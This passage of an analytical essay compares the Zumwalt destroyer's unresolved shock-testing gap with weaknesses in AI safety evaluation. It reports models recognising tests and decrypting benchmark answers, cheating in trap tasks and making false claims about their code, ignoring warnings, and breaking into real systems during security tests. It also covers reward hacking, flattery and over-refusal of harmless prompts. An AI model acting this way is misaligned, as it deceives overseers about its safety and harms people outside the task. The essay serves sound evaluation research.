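Training the model to reason made it far more willing to give harmful answers, and training it on short refusals left it worse at reasoning than it had been at the start. Refusals with long reasoning harmed its reasoning less but were also less effective at preventing harmful answers. When another model in the study, LIMO, was trained on these longer refusals, its accuracy on the science test fell from 49.5 to 41.4 percent and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

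The short refusals all came with the same brief reasoning, which may have trained the model to reason less about everything, so other methods may avoid much of the loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training can avoid this loss if developers adjust only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, and proposes choosing moderately difficult examples and giving rewards that a computer can check. The conflict that Huang and colleagues found is real for the method they used but isn't a general rule.

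Refusing harmless requests is a more direct drawback. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model refused 1.6 percent of harmless prompts before safety training. Two kinds of safety training raised that rate to 41.2 and 36.4 percent.

These studies show that safety and usefulness can compete, but they are weaker examples of an unnoticed loss, because reasoning accuracy and refusal of harmless prompts are both easy to test. A commercial developer would notice at once if its model lost half its accuracy. The danger is greater for properties that nobody checks before release, such as flattery in OpenAI's case.

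### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

AI companies had every reason to pursue a higher score, since they advertise it when they release a model. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems by the time OpenAI announced it, which suggests that high scores still reflected ability at real mathematics. OpenAI could not have trained the model on the answers to those problems, because nobody had them.

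There was some reason to suspect that memorised answers had raised the scores, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25 percent) and three of those OpenAI had seen (11 percent). Eight solved problems are too few for a precise comparison, but memorised answers would produce the opposite difference. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98 percent leaves hardly any room for an advantage from memorisation. If Epoch still holds back 20 in every 48 problems, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 95 percent of the held-back ones.

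The benchmark has since lost much of its usefulness for another reason. The best models now solve nearly all of it, so the score no longer shows which is better. But the score tracked the intended ability until it was close to the maximum.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ first in how easily a system can raise the score without having the property. A coding model can pass a badly protected test by exiting early, and a chatbot can win approval by flattering. FrontierMath's problems are kept private, so there is no comparably easy way to get the answers. Golechha and colleagues' comparison models went through the same training with the same reward, but with the loopholes closed, they could not raise the score by those three tricks. Strong optimisation is therefore less of a problem when the scoring is hard to fool, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that optimisation lowers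 true performance less when the reward model is better.

Most safety benchmarks measure a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, so a high score carries over to other settings less reliably than a high score in mathematics does. Solving a new and difficult problem shows that a model can solve such problems in any setting, while refusing a harmful request shows only how it responds to that request in that form. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models answered normal questions well but behaved badly when a question looked like code.

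Independent checks explain much of the remaining difference between these cases. Open problems gave mathematicians evidence independent of FrontierMath, and the gold score provided an independent check in the experiments with reward models. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was not independent because it shared a source of error with the training. The testers who thought the model felt wrong did provide an independent check, but the company gave their impressions less weight than the quantitative results.

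On all of these points, the usual safety benchmark is closer to the failures than to FrontierMath. A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, most benchmarks test only single prompts, and there is no equivalent of an open math problem that would independently confirm a model's good behaviour. Keeping the prompts secret would help prevent developers from training on them, but a model whose behaviour depends on the setting could still pass a test it had never seen if the test looked like ordinary conversation.

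## What the comparison supports in AI evaluation, and where it breaks down

The Zumwalt comparison supports the claim that an organisation can measure one component of safety carefully, use the product for years, and still not know whether the product is safe overall. It can't show the stronger claim that raising a safety score makes an AI system less safe, because nobody has established that lowering the ship's radar cross-section (RCS) made it less tough. AI developers are in a similar position to the Navy, and some practices that would improve the Navy's evidence would also improve theirs. But unlike a hull, a model may recognise that it is being tested, so AI evaluation also needs methods that naval testing doesn't provide.

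### What an analogy can carry over

To argue from analogy is to infer that a feature of one case is probably also present in another because the two cases share other features. This works only if the shared features help produce the inferred one. If a ship develops electrical faults, another ship with the same electrical system may well develop them too, but having been launched on the same day of the week is no reason to expect them.

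For the fourth premise, the ship and AI evaluation share a target that is easy to measure, pressure to meet it, and a more important property that nobody measures well. The analogy would also need evidence that pursuing the target damaged that property. The ship can't provide this evidence, because DOT&E found that the class's survivability cannot be determined. Evidence that a score can rise while something else gets worse has to come from AI itself, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and the comparison with the ship doesn't strengthen it.

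The Navy's record shows a long-lasting gap in knowledge about how the Zumwalt class would withstand an underwater explosion. The comparison is useful for asking whether AI developers work under conditions that let a similar gap develop and persist.

### Conditions the two cases share

In both warship design and AI evaluation, people value many properties and measure few of them well. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and only five cover failures that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as mistakes on data unlike the training data.

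Safety work also draws on the same resources as other work. The Navy spent money budgeted for shock-testing components on other things. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. This suggests that fast training had been competing with safety work for staff, computing power or time.

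AI evaluators sometimes have to rely on a short test. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit without developing more hard tasks. With some further information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR did not blame a deadline, so this is weaker evidence of schedule pressure than the Navy's own explanation for its outdated damage models.

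Both warships and AI systems also change after testing. The Navy's models of battle damage describe an earlier configuration of the ship. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its reviews in October and November, after Anthropic had released newer models. Changing a model's tools, memory or filters can also affect how safely it behaves, even if the model itself stays the same.

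### How hard each process searches

Naval designers compared a small number of hulls, while training adjusts millions or billions of a model's parameters over many small steps, each aimed at a higher reward. A search that large is much more likely to turn up flaws in the scoring that a design office would never come across.

The analogy is weaker because the mechanisms probably differ. If stealth harmed the Zumwalt, it probably did so by taking weight and space from protection. In the experiments with reward models and coding tasks, the AI system found answers that scored higher than they deserved. Making the ship larger eased the tradeoff by giving its designers room for both stealth and armour, but training a model longer on the same flawed reward gives it more opportunities to exploit the flaw. The comparison therefore probably understates the danger of training on a bad score.

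If a developer doesn't train on its safety benchmarks and uses them only to examine finished models, the pressure on the score is much weaker, although choosing the best-scoring of several versions still applies some. But outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has done this. Cotra writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

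### Models that recognise a test

A hull reflects radar the same way whether the radar belongs to an enemy or a test range. Some other engineered products behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test, an example that Issues in Science and Technology uses to warn about AI. The engineers had to build that response deliberately, but a model can acquire one without anyone intending it.

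Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* described cases where a model worked out which public test of web research it was taking and decrypted the answers. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

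Exact comparisons between models are less reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured models' recognition of tests using transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. The choice of model used to produce the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in the measurements and could change the ranking. Prompts that worked well for measuring recognition in one model gave results near chance for others.

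Recognising a test matters for safety if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looks for this in automated audits of its models, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Writing on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that reached this level:

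| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't measure how much better or worse the models behaved as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this. A model that is slightly more careful during tests could produce the same 43 percent as one that hides serious faults.

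A small experiment on a related model suggests that telling a model it is being evaluated can reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts a model to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent.

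Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of attempts on a wider set of such situations, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But some of its apparently honest solutions came with false statements about the numbers in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap. It seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, so most of its advantage may have come from recognising traps. These findings come from only a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, the benchmark showed a large improvement in honesty when the actual improvement was small.

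OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed mistaken beliefs about the evaluation's purpose. For instance, an agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the warning is part of a test of persistence.

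Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that an evaluation was under way made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective and stating a wrong one moved the results a long way in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's line had such an effect, since it told the model both that this was a benchmark and what it measured. A score can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

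Unlike a ship, a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers have one response to this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave this way. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also worked on a model whose creators knew what difference they had trained into it, which is easier than finding a difference nobody planned.

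### Cheap retests and a notorious ship

An AI company can run a dangerous test on a copy of a model and then delete the copy, which the Navy can't do with a destroyer. The company therefore has a weaker excuse than the Navy for leaving a system untested after a change.

Running a test is only part of the work, however. Evaluators also have to write tasks hard enough to be informative, as METR's experience with Mythos 5 shows, and check that the grading is right. Repeating a test can also spoil it. If a developer changes a model after every failure and reruns the same test, the test gradually becomes part of the training, even if nobody copies its questions. Retesting is most useful when some of the tasks are new each time.

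The Zumwalt attracts attention because it looks strange, cost a great deal and lost its main weapon. A case chosen for those reasons can show that a long gap in testing can occur in a large, closely audited programme, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would need to examine every warship class over some period, including those that passed their trials and drew little attention. For AI, the reviews of hundreds of benchmarks already provide a better estimate of how often measurement is poor than case studies of ships could.

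### Two verdicts from outside testers

In October 2026, an outside review of Anthropic by METR reached a conclusion that resembles DOT&E's in some ways. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. But they found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

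Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledged that the models might recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believed. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the report's conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

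The METR review allows risk to be low even though alignment is unproven. Similarly, a puppy of unknown temper is low risk because it is small, but that tells us little about its temper and stops being useful as the dog grows. The review's reassurance also weakens as models become more capable.

DOT&E published no such best guess about the Zumwalt. It was judging one property of a physical system and could name the missing evidence: updated damage models, and a shock trial or an adequate substitute. METR was judging the likelihood of a catastrophe, which depends on a model's abilities, its alignment and the safeguards around it. The field has no agreed test, equivalent to a shock trial, that would settle whether a model is aligned. METR's verdict is therefore more reassuring for the present, but it is harder to say what evidence would complete it.

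The review was also light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

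### Why "not shown" is a separate verdict

A test can fail to show that a system is safe because the system fails, or because the test could not have told the difference. Let *u* be the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes with probability *p*. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

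P(misaligned | pass) = *up* / (*up* + 1 − *u*)

If *u* is 0.10 and a misaligned model passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.01. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and passes 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 0.095. It would be wrong to call the model safe because of a pass in the second case, but also wrong to call it unsafe, since the pass gives no reason to raise the original estimate.

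*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision is very close to DOT&E's "cannot be determined".

When a ship's safety has not been shown, DOT&E keeps the test requirement open and asks the Navy to document the risk to the crew in the meantime. Treating an unproven system as safe would give developers a reason to avoid informative tests, but treating it as unsafe would rule out every new ship before its shock trial and every new AI model before its evaluation. An AI company could follow DOT&E's approach by listing the properties it has not established and limiting uses that depend on them.

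### Minimum standards instead of maximum scores

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) suggests using a measure to set a standard when the pressure to maximise it would be harmful. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a target has less incentive to pursue sales that alienate customers than one who earns more with every sale. A developer could similarly require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of harmful requests and at most 3 percent of harmless ones, then use other criteria to choose among the models that qualify.

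A standard can itself become a target. Manheim describes how airlines responded to a limit on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to it as possible. The Zumwalt programme similarly planned for exactly the minimum number of missile cells and gun rounds. A standard can also be too easy, leaving no reason to improve once everyone meets it.

In experiments with reward models, Gao and colleagues found support for stopping optimization early, but they could see where the true score peaked only because a second model supplied that score. A company setting a limit for a real chatbot has to guess where the peak is, and no study has yet shown that such limits make released models safer.

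### Withheld, varied and after-the-fact measures

People can't tailor their work to a measure they don't know. Manheim warns that they gradually work out what earns rewards, so a secret measure works best if evaluators use it once and replace it. Choosing tests at random helps in a similar way. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation and a developer has trained its model to handle 80 of them. If an evaluator always uses the same 10 and the developer knows which, the model can pass every time. If the evaluator draws 10 at random, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one is among the 20 the developer neglected.

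Adding different measures reduces the pressure to neglect whatever the main score omits. In Manheim's example, if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's results, science and art count for nothing, so even a rough measure of them is valuable. Extra measures don't help if they share a weakness, as OpenAI's training signal and user test for GPT-4o did.

Evaluators can also wait until the results are in to choose part of the measure, such as how much weight each test gets. This makes gaming harder but looks arbitrary to the people whose work is under review. Manheim recommends that someone not directly involved make the decision, using a process known to everyone in advance.

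Withheld questions, such as those in FrontierMath, have proved useful for measuring AI ability, but they offer less protection in tests of behaviour because a model can recognise the style of a trap it has never seen. According to Issues in Science and Technology, withheld and frequently changed tests are necessary but only partly solve the tendency of measures to become less reliable under pressure.

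Searching the records of what models have already done avoids some of these problems, since the behaviour happened before anyone chose what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, which looked for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

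Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that searching transcripts afterward can find failures that earlier tests missed. However, the search covered one kind of failure, and the models had already gained access to other people's systems by the time it began.

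### Testing the system people use

DOT&E wants a shock trial of a Zumwalt with its new missiles installed, because a trial of the earlier design would leave out equipment that could fail. AI evaluators likewise choose between testing a model alone and testing the finished product. The models in Anthropic's security incidents ran without the safeguards that accompany its released models. That is standard for measuring a model's capabilities, but it doesn't measure the risk from the finished product. Testing the product with its filters, however, can end up measuring only the filters, as in two of AIR-BENCH Live's results.

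The United States already applies a version of this principle to medical devices that use AI. The Food and Drug Administration asks for an advance plan that states how a device will change and how each change will be validated. Issues in Science and Technology also proposes giving benchmarks an expiry date, after which they are invalid unless someone confirms that they still measure what they should.

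Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the best evidence that this kind of testing is worthwhile for AI. It revealed a gap that the safety evaluations could not have shown on their own. OpenAI has begun to track that gap directly, but there is no evidence yet that tracking it has made a model safer.

### Publishing what nobody measured

A benchmark's creators know best what they left out. Yu and colleagues recommend that they list the risks they exclude and the kind of use they assume. The creators of a jailbreak benchmark could state, for example, that it doesn't cover manipulation spread over several messages. Listing these limits takes almost no effort, but only about a third of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed included such a list.

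Companies can do the same for whole models. In its risk report, Anthropic admitted the limits of its tests and described failures in its own practice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several of these failures, including a run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Publishing such information helps critics make better judgements but also exposes the company to criticism, so companies need a commitment or a rule to keep them publishing in a bad year.

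Outside review seems to have improved at least one of these documents. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also prepared an updated review because it expected changes to the public report. A better argument makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to find, but it doesn't make the model safer.

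### A legal duty to test

US law has required realistic tests of weapons' survivability since 1986, when Congress acted after a dispute over the Army's tests of its Bradley armoured vehicle. A major weapon system designed to protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until survivability testing is complete. Testers fire weapons likely to appear in combat at a system equipped for combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests early in a programme by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the Pentagon will evaluate survivability instead.

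The live-fire law doesn't mention shock trials by name, but DOT&E considers one necessary to assess the Zumwalt adequately against underwater weapons. The Navy still hasn't paid for it. This can happen partly because the law's main penalty is to hold back further production, which has little force once a class has stopped at three ships. Under the law, the money for tests also comes out of the weapon's own budget, so a shock trial competes with the programme's other purchases.

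A law on AI testing could fail in the same ways. If it applied only before public release, it would not cover the period when a company uses a new model internally. According to Anthropic's own risk report, catastrophic harm is less likely from outside use than from internal use. If developers had to pay for the tests out of each project's budget, they would have a reason to keep the tests small. A fee on all developers, paid into a fund that the evaluators control, would remove that incentive.

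### Testers who can delay a release

DOT&E was independent enough to report that the Zumwalt's survivability was unknown, but it could not make the Navy hold the shock trial. An evaluator has more influence if it can delay a release when the developer skips a test.

AI evaluators have recently gained access but not this power. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to bank supervisors working inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong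 social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

Access is useful even without authority. Anthropic discovered the transcripts containing the fourth security incident while preparing material for METR. But METR can't use its access to stop a release, and Anthropic's own promises to stop have become weaker. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had delayed Mythos at a cost to itself.

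A power to delay could also do harm. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An evaluator might therefore block a safe model because of a bad test, or approve a dangerous one and lend it credibility. The power is easiest to justify where the evaluator only has to check whether the developer ran a specified test on the version it plans to use and reported the result. DOT&E could make this kind of check for the Zumwalt without waiting for better science, since everyone agrees that the shock trial has not taken place.
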